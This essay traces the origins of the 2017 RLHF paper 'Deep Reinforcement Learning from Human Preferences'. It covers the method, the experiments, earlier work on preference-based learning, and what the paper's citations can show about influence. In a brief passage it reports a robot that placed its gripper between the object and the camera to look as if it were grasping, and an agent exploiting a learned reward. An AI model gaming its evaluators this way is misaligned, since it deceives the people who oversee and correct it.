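# The Intellectual Sources of "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017)

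## What the 2017 paper did, and what would count as a source

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a family of methods that train an AI system on people's judgments of its behaviour, instead of on a score that a programmer wrote in advance. Chatbot developers later adopted it widely. An early RLHF method came from researchers at two AI laboratories: Paul Christiano, Tom Brown and Dario Amodei at OpenAI, and Jan Leike, Miljan Martic and Shane Legg at DeepMind. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), they trained agents to play Atari video games and move simulated robots without showing the agents a score. People watched pairs of short video clips and chose the better clip in each pair, and the agents learned from those choices.

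The paper's ideas could have come from academic work on learning from preferences, Christiano's earlier writing, or the theory of human–machine cooperation that Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley was developing at the time. Which of these mattered, and for what, depends on what the method consists of.

### Rewards, and the trouble with writing them

In reinforcement learning an agent learns by trial and error. At each time step $t$ it receives an observation $o_t$, such as the current screen of a game, and responds with an action $a_t$. The environment then returns a number, the reward $r_t$. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy, and training adjusts the policy so that the total reward goes up. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012), in *APRIL*, write the quantity to maximise, for a policy $\pi$, as

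$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{h=0}^{\infty} \gamma^h\, r(s_h)\right]$$

Here $s_h$ is the state of the environment after $h$ steps, $\gamma$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all sources of randomness.

Somebody has to supply the reward function $r$. This is simple for an Atari game, because the game keeps score, but in other tasks the function is easy to get wrong. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, repeat a textbook example in which a vacuum robot earns reward for the act of cleaning up dirt, so its best policy is to repeatedly dump the dirt out and clean it up again. Even a reward function with the right optimum can be hard to learn from if the agent almost never earns any reward. Wirth, Akrour and colleagues (2017), in *A Survey of Preference-Based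 Reinforcement Learning Methods*, note that the choice of reward affects how learning progresses as well as what the agent ends up doing, and that designing a good reward often takes a lot of knowledge about the task.

One way around the difficulty is to extract a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour, as Ng and Russell (2000) set out to do in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. If a person drives a car, for example, the algorithm looks for a reward function under which that driving would have been the best thing to do. Usually many reward functions fit, so the algorithm needs a further rule for choosing among them. It also needs behaviour that is at least approximately good and, above all, someone who can produce it.

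Christiano and colleagues wanted to handle tasks for which it is hard both to write a reward function and to give useful demonstrations. The reward for a robot cleaning a table or scrambling an egg, for example, would have to be a function of its sensor readings, and it isn't clear how to construct one. A simple approximation will often produce behaviour that earns a high score but isn't what people want. Demonstrations don't help much either if the robot has many joints and a body quite unlike a human one. People can still watch an attempt and recognise whether it is any good.

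The direct way to use that ability would be to have a person give the rewards. But deep reinforcement learning, in which the policy is a neural network with many layers, takes hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, and nobody can watch all of it. "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" estimates that the amount of human feedback has to fall by several orders of magnitude, and it aims to use feedback that people without technical training can give.

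### From choices to rewards

Their solution puts a second neural network between the person and the agent. Alongside the policy $\pi$, the method maintains a reward model $\hat r$ (the authors' own term is "reward predictor"), which takes an observation and an action and predicts how much reward that step deserves. Three processes update the two networks:

1. The policy acts in the environment and produces trajectories, which are records of what the agent observed and did. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to increase the sum of the predicted rewards $\hat r(o_t, a_t)$.
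2. The system selects pairs of trajectory segments, stretches of one to two seconds, and shows them to a person as video clips. The person prefers one or the other, declares a tie, or answers "can't tell".
3. Supervised learning adjusts $\hat r$ so that it fits the comparisons.

All three processes run at the same time. The person keeps receiving new behaviour to judge, the reward model keeps training on new judgments, and the agent keeps training on the latest version of the predicted reward. In *Learning through human feedback*, DeepMind's announcement of the work, Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) describe the design as separating learning the goal from learning the behaviour that achieves it. This separation saves human time because the reward model can score millions of steps that no person sees.

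The delicate part is getting from choices to numbers. A person who prefers the left clip has given no reward for any particular moment in it. Christiano and colleagues therefore treat the reward as a hidden quantity that explains the choice, and assume that the chance of choosing a segment is proportional to the exponential of its summed reward. For segments $\sigma^1$ and $\sigma^2$,

$$\hat P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat r(o^1_t, a^1_t)}{\exp \sum_t \hat r(o^1_t, a^1_t) + \exp \sum_t \hat r(o^2_t, a^2_t)}$$

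Fitting $\hat r$ then means minimising the cross-entropy loss, a standard measure of how badly a set of predicted probabilities fits what happened:

$$\text{loss}(\hat r) = -\sum_{(\sigma^1,\sigma^2,\mu)\in D} \mu(1)\log \hat P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] + \mu(2)\log \hat P[\sigma^2 \succ \sigma^1]$$

The minus sign applies to both terms. $D$ is the database of judgments, which excludes "can't tell" answers. For each judgment, $\mu$ puts all the weight on the chosen segment, or half on each in a tie.

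In a small example with two clips of three steps each, the reward model gives the steps of the first clip 0.5, 0.5 and 1.0, and those of the second 0, 0.5 and 0.5, so the sums are 2 and 1. The predicted probability that a person prefers the first clip is $e^2/(e^2+e^1)$, or about 0.73. If the person chooses the first clip, this comparison adds $-\ln 0.73 \approx 0.31$ to the loss. If the person chooses the second, it adds $-\ln 0.27 \approx 1.31$, and training lowers the rewards in the first clip and raises those in the second. Unexpected choices lead to larger adjustments, because the size of the adjustment is proportional to the probability the model gave to the clip the person rejected. That probability is 0.73 if the person chooses the second clip and 0.27 if the person chooses the first.

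The formula follows the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, which estimates scores from pairwise preferences. The authors compare it to the Elo ratings of chess, where the difference between two players' points gives the odds that one beats the other. Only differences matter in both systems, so adding the same constant to every step's reward does not change the predictions for clips of equal length. The authors therefore shift and rescale the predicted rewards to a fixed mean and spread before using them to train the agent.

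People also misclick. Under the plain formula, when the two sums differ by 10, choosing the option with the lower sum is almost impossible, so a single slip would add about 10 to the loss. "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" instead assumes that a person answers at random 10% of the time, which caps the loss from a slip at about 3 for any gap. The system also trains several reward models (three in most experiments), each on its own random resample of the comparisons, and averages their results. To choose which pairs to show the person, it draws ten times as many candidates as it needs and selects those on which the models' predictions vary most.

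"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" trained its agents with existing algorithms, advantage actor-critic for Atari and trust region policy optimization for the robots, with settings close to the usual ones. Both algorithms adjust the policy directly to increase reward. The paper used this type because it copes comparatively well with a reward function that changes during training.

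### What the experiments found

To measure success, "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" used tasks with a known reward that could be hidden from the agent. These were eight simulated robotics tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, and seven Atari games. To hide the reward, the researchers covered the score on the Atari screen and removed the rule that ends an episode when a robot falls over, since an agent could learn from the ending alone that falling is bad.

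Contractors gave most of the feedback. Their instructions, in the appendix to *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, were to pick the clip "in which better things happen", with a line or two on what counts as better in each task. For the Hopper, a one-legged robot, moving to the right comes first and height breaks ties. Atari raters had to play the game for five minutes beforehand. An average answer took three to five seconds, and a whole experiment took between 30 minutes and five hours of human time. The paper compares the results with those from the same method using a synthetic rater, a program that always prefers the clip with the higher true reward, and with those from ordinary training on the true reward.

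On all eight robotics tasks, 700 comparisons were enough to come close to ordinary training, though training was less stable. With 1,400 synthetic comparisons the method did slightly better than ordinary training, perhaps because the learned reward also gives credit for behaviour that usually leads to reward. Human feedback ranged from half as efficient as synthetic feedback to equally efficient, except on the Ant, a walking robot. There, people did clearly better than the synthetic rater, apparently because they were told to give priority to the robot standing upright. However, these are simple targets, since the true rewards in all eight tasks are at most quadratic functions of quantities such as position and speed.

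Atari was harder. The human raters made 5,500 comparisons per game, and Christiano and colleagues report substantial learning on most of the seven. In BeamRider and Pong, 3,300 synthetic comparisons already matched ordinary training or came close. In Seaquest and Qbert synthetic feedback got near that level more slowly, and in SpaceInvaders and Breakout it never did. Real people were usually about as good as the synthetic rater or slightly worse, often comparable to it with 40% fewer labels. With human feedback the Qbert agent could not beat the first level; a second or two of Qbert may simply be too confusing to judge. Leike and colleagues are blunter and write that the system failed to work at all in "a couple of games like Qbert and Breakout". Enduro, a racing game, went the other way. An agent that explores at random seldom manages to overtake a car, so the score teaches it little, but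 the raters rewarded any progress towards overtaking and the agent did better than its conventionally trained counterpart. (An older algorithm, DQN, reaches about the same level without human help.)

Each curve for human feedback comes from a single run, while the others average three or five runs, so small differences between people and the synthetic rater mean little. Because time was short, one of the authors labelled two of the robotics tasks, Reacher and Cheetah.

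These benchmarks didn't need the method, because they already had reward functions. The more telling demonstration was of behaviours that had none. The Hopper learned to do backflips and land upright each time from 900 comparisons in less than an hour. The Half-Cheetah, a two-legged running robot, learned to move forward on one leg from 800, and an Enduro agent learned to drive level with other cars instead of passing them from about 1,300. OpenAI's announcement, *Learning from human preferences* (2017), reports that the backflip agent gathered about 70 hours of simulated experience in that time. The researchers spent two hours writing a backflip reward by hand and found the result much less elegant. They showed these behaviours only in videos, without scores. They also gave the feedback themselves, so the backflip is not evidence that a non-expert could have taught it, although Leike and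 colleagues present it that way.

People had to look at less than 1% of the agent's behaviour, according to the preprint's abstract. This is consistent with the Atari experiments, where 5,500 pairs of 25-step clips make 275,000 steps, a little over half a percent of a 50-million-step training run. The conference abstract gives a lower figure of about 0.1%. Either way, human labour was no longer the obvious bottleneck. Christiano and colleagues estimated that an Atari run cost about $25 in computing and $36 in labour at the US minimum wage.

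### Which parts carried the weight

The authors then removed parts of the method one at a time, using synthetic feedback throughout. The results are relevant to the method's origins because they show which parts it depended on.

Comparisons had to be collected throughout training. When they all came at the start, the reward model learned only part of the true reward, and the agent exploited what was missing. In Pong it sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and repeated the same volley endlessly. This happens because a better policy reaches situations that the early clips never showed, where the reward model has to extrapolate. Leike and colleagues explain that when the model predicts too high a reward, the agent has an incentive to pursue it. Later feedback corrects such errors if the person can see what is wrong. In one of OpenAI's trials, a robot that was supposed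 to grasp an object instead placed its gripper between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be holding it. More comparisons would have rewarded this behavior, and the researchers had to add visual cues for depth.

Using short clips also mattered, because on the robotics tasks single frames would have required many more comparisons for the same result. Longer clips give the reward model more information per comparison but less per frame, and people need a moment to work out what they are looking at however short the clip is. Christiano and colleagues chose roughly the shortest clips for which that moment no longer took up most of the time spent on a comparison.

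The case for comparisons over scores is more mixed. People found it much easier to give consistent comparisons than consistent absolute scores, which was the main reason for using comparisons. On the robotics tasks, predicting comparisons also worked much better than predicting the true total rewards, probably because the scale of rewards varies so much there. On Atari, neither was consistently better. "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" calls its selection of questions by disagreement a crude approximation, and in some tasks this worked worse than picking pairs at random.

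### Three candidates, and three meanings of "source"

The oldest candidate is preference-based reinforcement learning, a line of academic research dating from about 2011 in which agents learn from comparisons or rankings instead of numerical rewards. Akrour and colleagues, who had swarms of robots in mind, assume an expert who can hardly design a reward function or demonstrate the target behaviour but can still rank what the robots do.

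In 2014, Christiano had proposed approval-directed agents, which have no goals of their own and take whichever action a human overseer would rate most highly. He considered this design safer because he expected a slightly flawed specification to produce an unhelpful agent rather than one that works against its users.

The remaining candidate is the assistance game, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2016 as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL). A human and a robot play for the same reward, but only the human knows what it is, so both benefit when the human teaches the robot about it.

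Saying that a body of ideas "influenced" the 2017 paper could mean at least three things. The ideas could be a source of method, supplying a technique such as the preference formula or the comparison of clips. They could be a source of motive, giving the researchers a reason to do the work. Or they could be a later reading, a framework that describes the work correctly but played no part in causing it. The same body of ideas can be one of these and not the others. For example, someone worried about machines with badly specified goals might look for a remedy and find a ready-made algorithm in a robotics journal. The worry would then be the motive for the paper, and the journal would be the source of its method.

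Each meaning also requires different evidence. A claim about method needs a detailed comparison of the algorithms and some sign that the authors knew the earlier one. A claim about motive has to rest on what the authors wrote or said about their reasons, preferably before the work was finished. For a later reading, a mathematical argument is enough, because whether the 2017 method satisfies the definition of an assistance game doesn't depend on whether any of the six authors had heard of one.

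A resemblance between two works can be mistaken for influence. In *Meaning and understanding in the history of ideas*, the historian Skinner (1969) warned that a historian who is reminded of a similar argument in an earlier work may wrongly suppose that the later writer meant to refer to it, and speak of "influence". Looking for anticipations of later ideas in earlier works leads to similar mistakes. Skinner's example is Marsilius of Padua, whose remarks on rulers and legislators led modern scholars to debate whether he had founded the doctrine of the separation of powers. The remarks came from Aristotle, and the doctrine took shape centuries later in a debate that Marsilius could not have known about.

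Two works can also look alike for more ordinary reasons. They may have a common ancestor. For example, two algorithms that turn pairwise choices into scores are likely to resemble each other if both go back to Bradley and Terry. Their authors may have reached the same idea independently, as Newton and Leibniz did with calculus. Or the problem may allow few other solutions. If people can neither write a formula for a task nor demonstrate it, they can do little more than judge attempts at it, and a researcher who needs those judgments to be quick and consistent will probably soon think of comparisons.

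Proving strictly that a paper's idea descends from earlier work would require showing that its authors knew that work, could not have found the idea elsewhere, and would not have reached it on their own. Citations can often establish the first condition, but the third is almost impossible to establish. Hyrkkänen (1983), in *Vaikuteanalyysi ja sen vaihtoehdot aatehistoriallisessa tutkimuksessa*, a critique of influence-hunting in intellectual history, concludes that intellectual influence is practically impossible to prove. That seems too strict for a paper whose authors are alive, cite their predecessors and have published a good deal about their reasons, but it suggests how to weigh the evidence. A shared reliance on human judgment is weak evidence of descent, while a shared and unusual design choice is stronger, as is an author's explanation written before anyone had a stake in where the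 idea came from.

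## What the paper itself credits

Christiano and colleagues begin the related-work section of their preprint by listing ten papers on reinforcement learning from human ratings or rankings, published between 2011 and 2016. They add a few on learning from preferences in general, and a few on human preferences outside reinforcement learning, for example in designing animations. These lists show only that they knew the field. The sentences that follow tie particular parts of the method to particular papers.

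### Credits for the method

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* says its algorithm "follows the same basic approach" as two papers by Akrour and colleagues, *APRIL* (2012) and *Programming by Feedback* (2014). It lists its changes, made mostly to handle harder tasks and neural networks, and notes that it asks people about short clips, whereas Akrour and colleagues asked about whole trajectories.

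"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" credits a 2012 paper by Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli on learning from "trajectory preference queries" for its way of asking people for feedback, which it says "closely follows" theirs. The problem definition calls the comparisons "very similar" to those queries, except that the system can't be reset to an arbitrary state, so the two clips usually start from different situations. A footnote explains why the 2012 paper's assumption about starting states fails in the tasks studied here.

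*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* describes its rule for choosing which pairs to show as "similar to" the one in a 2014 robotics paper on active reward learning by Daniel and colleagues. It leaves a better rule to future work, citing *APRIL* again and a 2016 workshop paper that Leike co-wrote. It also cites Ho and Ermon as a precedent for its choice of reinforcement learning algorithm, because in 2016 they successfully used algorithms of the same type on problems with a changing reward.

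The credits to Akrour and Wilson are believable partly because they were inconvenient. Authors who submit to a machine learning conference want their work to look new, and saying that it follows "the same basic approach" as earlier work doesn't help. NIPS 2017 (now NeurIPS) published three reviews of the paper. One reviewer liked the approach and expected it to get a lot of attention, another called it a trivial extension of earlier methods, and the third hesitated to accept the paper because it was "not sufficiently different from previous work on preference-based RL", citing a 2016 paper by Wirth and colleagues as an example. None of the reviews mentions assistance games. The reviewers had read the paper's account of its predecessors, so their reviews aren't fully independent evidence, but they evidently found that account natural.

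Still, the word "follows" doesn't prove that Christiano and colleagues started from these papers. In an early version of the preprint, they also write that TAMER, an older method for training agents with human feedback, "follows our approach of learning a reward function". Knox and Stone published TAMER in 2009, so "follows" can only mean there that the two methods are similar.

The early text traces the preference formula to a choice rule by Luce and Shepard and calls it "a standard modeling assumption in preference learning". Bradley and Terry appear only in later texts, although the formula is the same. The later attribution is correct, but it doesn't show where the researchers first encountered the formula.

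Research on citation gives a rough idea of how reliably such credits indicate influence. In *Status drives how we cite*, Teplitskiy, Duede and colleagues (2020) asked 9,380 authors how much particular references had influenced the research choices in their papers. Respondents rated 54% of the 17,154 references as having had a minor or very minor influence. References they discovered while drafting the manuscript scored about one point lower on a five-point scale than those they had known before the project began, and they also knew the contents of these later discoveries less well. These are self-reports across many fields, so they can't be used to calculate the probability that any one citation in the 2017 paper reflects influence.

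The ten papers in the opening list look like references that authors often find late and read quickly. Wilson's paper doesn't, because someone had to read it closely to see which of its assumptions would fail on a simulated robot. Close reading is necessary for influence but not sufficient, as Teplitskiy and colleagues point out, and someone could have done it after the algorithm was already running. The citations show that the authors knew the earlier work well by the time they wrote, but not when they came across it.

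### The concerns in the introduction

On the scale in that survey, a reference that shaped the choice of method gets a 4, and one that motivated the entire project gets a 5. If any citations in the 2017 paper deserve a 5, they are probably in the second paragraph of the introduction. There Christiano and colleagues write that the difficulty of specifying a reward "underlies recent concerns about misalignment between our values and the objectives" of reinforcement learning systems. They cite three works for this:

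- *Superintelligence* (2014), a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom
- "Should we fear supersmart robots?" (2016), an article by Stuart Russell in *Scientific American*
- *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), a preprint by six researchers, among them Christiano and Amodei

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" adds that successfully communicating our actual objectives to agents would be a significant step towards addressing these concerns. It cites the three works to explain why the method would matter if it worked, and doesn't credit any of them with a part of the algorithm. It cites *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* once more, in connection with the bizarre behaviour of agents that maximise an incomplete reward.

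An introduction also has to persuade readers that the work matters. *Do "bad" citations have "good" effects?* (2023) distinguishes substantive citing, where the cited work influenced the authors, from rhetorical citing, which is meant to persuade readers and may involve works the authors have hardly read. Research reviewed in *Citation accuracy, citation noise, and citation bias* (2025) suggests that rhetorical citing is common, with researchers citing to defend their claims, convince others and strengthen their own position. A famous book about dangerous machines would be well suited to rhetorical citing.

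*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* would be harder to dismiss this way, because two of its co-authors, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, also co-wrote the 2017 paper a year later.

The team was already worried about this before writing the paper. The paper leaves open whether Bostrom or Russell had influenced any of them.

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" also cites Ng and Russell's 2000 paper on inverse reinforcement learning, as an alternative that doesn't suit its tasks. So the early preprint already refers to Russell's work twice, once for a worry and once for a method it doesn't use, but neither reference is to assistance games.

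### The paragraph on assistance games

Christiano and colleagues mention assistance games in only one three-sentence paragraph of the current version of the preprint, dated 17 February 2023. They write that their work "could also be seen of [sic] a specific instance" of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. After summarizing the framework in one sentence, they add that in their own setting the human is "only allowed to interact with this game by stating their preferences".

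The wording differs from that of the method credits, which plainly link a part of the system to earlier work. The algorithm follows Akrour, and the elicitation closely follows Wilson. Here the subject is the work as a whole, "could" presents the connection as a possibility, and "also" adds it to a description that was already complete. The paper doesn't name any component taken from the framework, and the only difference it mentions is the limit on what the human can do, whereas it lists several for Akrour and Wilson. The paragraph comes after all the comparisons with earlier algorithms, just before the paper states its own contribution.

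Read literally, the sentence classifies the work, which fits better if the framework was a later interpretation than if it was a source of the method. But someone influenced by the framework from the beginning might have written the same sentence, since the general idea of a shared reward doesn't include comparing video clips.

Earlier versions of the paper make the paragraph look more like an afterthought. In the early preprint, the statement of the contribution directly follows the discussion of TAMER, and the references don't include the 2016 paper by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues. The conference text of December 2017 also lacks the paragraph, although it already has several other changes that appear in the current preprint.

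| | Early preprint | Conference text (2017) | Current preprint (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paragraph on assistance games | No | No | Yes |
| Credit to Bradley and Terry for the formula | No | Yes | Yes |
| Citation of a 2013 TAMER paper by Knox and Stone | No | Yes | Yes |
| Thanks to Owain Evans for reading a draft | No | Yes | Yes |
| Mentions of Wirth and colleagues (2016) in related work | One | Two | One |

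Lack of space could explain the gap in the conference text. NIPS limited submissions to eight pages, not counting references, and the related-work section there is much shorter than in the preprint. Christiano et al. may have written the paragraph and then cut it, which would mean they considered it less essential than the credits to Akrour, Wilson and Daniel, which they kept. Or they may have added it to the preprint separately. Either way, they produced a full account of the method and its predecessors without it.

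A reviewer's request is a less likely explanation for the paragraph on assistance games. No reviewer asks for the topic in the published reviews, and authors who wanted to satisfy a reviewer would have put the paragraph in the conference text. A reader of the early preprint could have suggested it privately. Reviewers' requests can still be hard to refuse. Barnett, in *Are peer reviewers influenced by their work being cited?*, analysed more than 37,000 reviews from four journals and found that reviewers who asked for a citation to their own work were much less likely to approve the article. In the second round, reviewers whose work the authors had cited were more likely to approve. Milder pressure may explain the extra mention of Wirth and colleagues, which is only in the conference text, since a reviewer had named their paper as too similar.

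### Thanks and omissions

The early preprint thanks eight people for reading drafts, and the later texts add Owain Evans. At least three of these nine readers had published on closely related technical problems. Olivier Pietquin and Bilal Piot had co-written the paper on score-based inverse reinforcement learning, one of the ten in the opening list, and Evans was a co-author, with Leike, of the workshop paper on choosing which rewards to observe. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell, Pieter Abbeel and Anca Dragan, who wrote the 2016 assistance-game paper, are not among the nine.

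This is weak evidence about where the ideas came from, because people usually read a draft after its ideas are settled, and a conversation a year earlier might not be acknowledged. It also doesn't mean that the two groups were unfamiliar with each other's work. Abbeel co-wrote four papers in the early reference list, including the one on trust region policy optimization, the algorithm used to train the simulated robots.

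Christiano's own posts on approval-directed agents are also missing from the reference list. The only reference with his name on it is *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. The list includes Russell's magazine article but no blog posts, which conference papers by convention seldom cite. The word "overseer" may be a trace of Christiano's posts. The paper assumes "a human overseer who can express preferences between trajectory segments", and in 2014 he had used the same word for the person whose ratings guide an approval-directed agent. But it is an ordinary English word, so this is weak evidence.

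Omissions of this kind are common. MacRoberts and MacRoberts (2010), in *Problems of citation analysis*, examined biogeography articles and found that the articles cited only certain types of influential work and left most of their influences uncited. Some ideas are too familiar to need attribution. Christiano and colleagues explain the basic loop of reinforcement learning without citing anyone, and in the early text they use Bradley and Terry's formula without mentioning either of them.

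For these reasons, the lack of citations to the posts is very little evidence about their influence. The first author wrote them informally, didn't have to look the ideas up, and would have had little reason to cite them even if the whole project had grown out of them. The early preprint's omission of assistance games is somewhat more informative. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had published at the same conference a year before, and theirs was the kind of recent technical paper that the authors cite freely elsewhere. The authors may have overlooked it, as they overlooked the 2013 paper on TAMER. But if they had knowingly taken part of their method from it, they would normally have cited it from the start, as they did with Akrour, Wilson and Daniel.

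## How the algorithm compares with earlier preference-based learning

Readers can check these credits by comparing the algorithms. Six of the method's eight main parts had been published by 2014, two years before Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced assistance games. But they were spread across half a dozen papers, and several relied on assumptions that would not have held in an Atari game.

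### Agents that learned from people's judgments

In the oldest of these systems, *TAMER* (Knox and Stone, 2008), a person watched an agent play Tetris and pressed buttons to signal approval or disapproval. The agent learned to predict these signals and took whichever action it expected the person to approve of most. For *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (2009), Knox and Stone recruited nine people to train agents for Tetris and nineteen for Mountain Car, a standard test problem in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth between two hills to gain enough momentum to climb out. At least a quarter of the trainers on each task could not program. Using two keys on a keyboard, the Tetris trainers got their agents to clear about 66 lines a game by the third game. The other learning methods in the comparison cleared at most five lines by then, although the best of them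 reached hundreds of thousands after thousands of games.

TAMER already has a separate model of human judgment that keeps working when the person stops giving feedback. Its agent takes the action with the highest predicted approval and doesn't add up future rewards, because Knox and Stone assume the trainer has already considered the long-term effects. A Mountain Car trainer therefore has to know that driving backwards, away from the goal, is sometimes right, and has to reward it. In the 2017 method, the person only judges what happens in a clip, and the learning algorithm works out how to produce more of what the person prefers.

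Two groups introduced comparisons into reinforcement learning at the same conference in 2011. In a given state, the algorithm in *Preference-Based Policy Iteration*, by Cheng and colleagues (2011), tries each action, follows its current policy to the end of the episode, and ranks the actions by how the attempts turn out. The journal version, *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2012) by Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues, starts from the observation that many real domains don't readily supply numerical feedback. In medicine, for example, any number assigned to a patient's death is fairly arbitrary, yet it affects what the agent learns. But no person took part in the learning, and the approach relied on a known reward function, as Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli pointed out in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* (2012).

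In *Preference-Based Policy Learning* (2011), Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag asked an expert to rank whole runs of a robot. They had robot swarms in mind, where simulation is slow and the desired behaviour is defined for the swarm as a whole. The robot demonstrates a policy, and the expert says whether this run was better than the best one so far. The robot then updates its estimate of the expert's preferences and picks a new policy to try. They tested this with one robot in a maze and then with two interacting robots.

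APRIL kept the loop and improved how the agent chose what to show the expert next. Akrour and colleagues tried it on Mountain Car and on a simulated cancer treatment in which the agent sets the drug dose over twelve months. A program stood in for the expert. On both problems the agent needed about 15 rankings to match inverse reinforcement learning, which had the advantage of an expert's demonstration to start from.

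In *Programming by Feedback* (2014), Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues turned to learning from experts who make mistakes. Their algorithm needed two comparisons on average to balance a pole on a cart, 15 to keep a simulated bicycle upright, and 30 to learn the target behaviour in a grid of 25 squares. The simulated users made more mistakes when the algorithm underestimated their competence, because it then improved slowly and kept showing them poor runs that were hard to tell apart.

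Wilson and colleagues objected to having experts rank long runs, because the expert has to know how well a policy should perform overall and the runs must be long enough to show it. They asked the expert to compare two short runs from the same starting state. These lasted 10 or 20 time steps in most tasks and 300 in a bicycle simulator, where that amounts to a few seconds of riding. They wanted to teach behaviours that an expert can recognise but that are hard to demonstrate, which is very close to the motivation of the 2017 paper.

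Instead of learning a reward, their agent assumes that the expert has a target policy in mind and tends to prefer whichever run is closer to what that policy would have done. On four small control problems, again with a program as the expert, the agent always found the target policy. On Mountain Car, 50 well-chosen questions worked as well as more than 500 random ones, but on two of the other problems choosing questions carefully made little difference.

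*Active Reward Learning* (2014) went back to scores. Daniel, Viering and colleagues argued that a comparison with the previous best gives only one bit of information, whereas psychological experiments suggest people can convey 1.6 to 3.9 bits about even a one-dimensional stimulus. Because scores are noisy, they used a reward model that estimates its own uncertainty, and the robot requested a rating only when that uncertainty was large compared with the noise. A five-fingered robot hand learned to lift a box of metal bars without tilting it. Each trial took 150 attempts, and the expert rated only six in one trial and twelve in another. In the last trial a thumb joint failed, and the robot requested 27 ratings in all as it found a different grip.

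Of the earlier methods, the one by Daniel and colleagues is closest in overall design to the 2017 method. In both, an ordinary learning algorithm trains on a separate reward model, the two improve together, and a person sees only a small part of the behaviour. Daniel and colleagues also explain that a reward model can't be built from early attempts alone, because an agent at the start of training is unlikely to produce any good examples. Christiano's team credits them only for the choice of questions, so the credits in the 2017 paper are accurate but don't cover every resemblance.

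### One comparison in two algorithms

The 2017 paper names APRIL as one of two models for its basic approach. To compare APRIL with the 2017 algorithm, we can follow a single judgment through each, using the Mountain Car task with the goal at the top of the right-hand slope.

APRIL describes a run by the share of time that the car spends in each of several typical situations, which the program finds by clustering its sensor and motor readings. Say there are three: the valley floor, the left slope and the right slope. The best run so far has the shares $u = (0.8, 0.1, 0.1)$ and the new one has $u' = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2)$. The expert prefers the new run. APRIL scores a run by a weighted sum of these shares, $\langle w, u\rangle$, and looks for small weights that put each preferred run ahead by a margin:

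$$\min_w\ \tfrac12\lVert w\rVert^2 + C\sum_i \xi_i \quad\text{subject to}\quad \langle w,\, u_i^{\text{better}} - u_i^{\text{worse}}\rangle \ge 1-\xi_i,\quad \xi_i \ge 0$$

Each $\xi_i$ lets the solution violate a ranking, with a penalty set by $C$. With only this one ranking, the solution is $w \approx (-2.1,\ 1.4,\ 0.7)$, which gives the valley floor a negative weight and both slopes positive ones. The left slope's weight is twice the right's, although the goal is on the right, because the new run added more time on the left slope than on the right. Ranking a run of up to a thousand steps doesn't show which steps mattered, so that has to be inferred from later rankings.

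The program then looks for the next policy to show the expert. For each candidate, it works out one set of weights assuming the expert prefers the candidate to the current best, and another assuming the expert doesn't. It picks the candidate for which the winner of the comparison has the highest expected score. The expert therefore has to judge every new policy the agent tries.

Christiano and colleagues didn't use Mountain Car, but their method would work on it as follows. The person sees two clips of about a second and a half, perhaps from quite different moments in training, one of the car climbing the right slope and one of it idling on the valley floor. If the reward network gives the idling clip the higher total but the person prefers the climb, training raises the predicted rewards in the climbing clip and lowers those in the other. Predictions for similar-looking moments also change,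 because the same network makes them all. Meanwhile the agent keeps practising, possibly for many thousands of steps before the person's next answer.

The two methods are more alike than this makes them look. If a run has $H$ steps and $c(s_t)$ is the cluster that step $t$ falls into, APRIL's score can be rewritten as

$$\langle w, u\rangle = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{t=1}^{H} w_{c(s_t)}$$

Each step earns the weight of its cluster, and the run's score is the average. So APRIL, too, explains a choice between two runs by hidden rewards for their individual steps. The 2017 method replaces the list of weights with a neural network and the run with a clip. This makes "the same basic approach" a fair description and more than a courtesy to earlier authors. (The 2017 paper is less accurate in saying that Akrour's group relied on hand-coded features, since APRIL's clusters needed no knowledge of the task.)

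By 2014, Akrour and colleagues had come closer still to the 2017 algorithm. In their grid and cart-pole experiments, they gave their estimate of the user's preferences to standard reinforcement learning algorithms. In the bicycle experiment, the standard algorithm they tried failed to produce a decent controller from the estimate, so they used a general-purpose search method instead.

### Where each part came from

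The table lists the earliest precedent for each part among the works discussed here, but older ones may exist. For example, Brochu and colleagues, working outside reinforcement learning, trained a model on people's rankings of computer-generated images in 2007. Both APRIL and *Programming by Feedback* discuss their work at length.

| Part of the 2017 method | Precedent | What changed in 2017 |
|---|---|---|
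| Comparisons instead of scores | Akrour and colleagues (2011), for runs; Cheng and colleagues (2011), for actions | People could also declare a tie or skip a pair |
| Short segments | Wilson and colleagues (2012) | The two clips usually start from different situations |
| Separate model of human judgment | Knox and Stone (2008), from approval signals; Akrour and colleagues (2011), from rankings | It predicts a reward for each step, which the agent adds up |
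| Preference formula | Bradley and Terry (1952) | It applies to sums of predicted rewards, with a fixed rate of random answers |
| Questions chosen by disagreement | Wilson and colleagues (2012) | The disagreement is between reward networks |
| Feedback throughout training | Knox and Stone (2008) | People and agent work at the same time, and questions become rarer |
| Deep network for the reward | Finn and colleagues (2016); Ho and Ermon (2016) | The network learns from comparisons instead of demonstrations |
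| Standard deep reinforcement learning on a changing reward | Ho and Ermon (2016) | Atari games as well as simulated robots |

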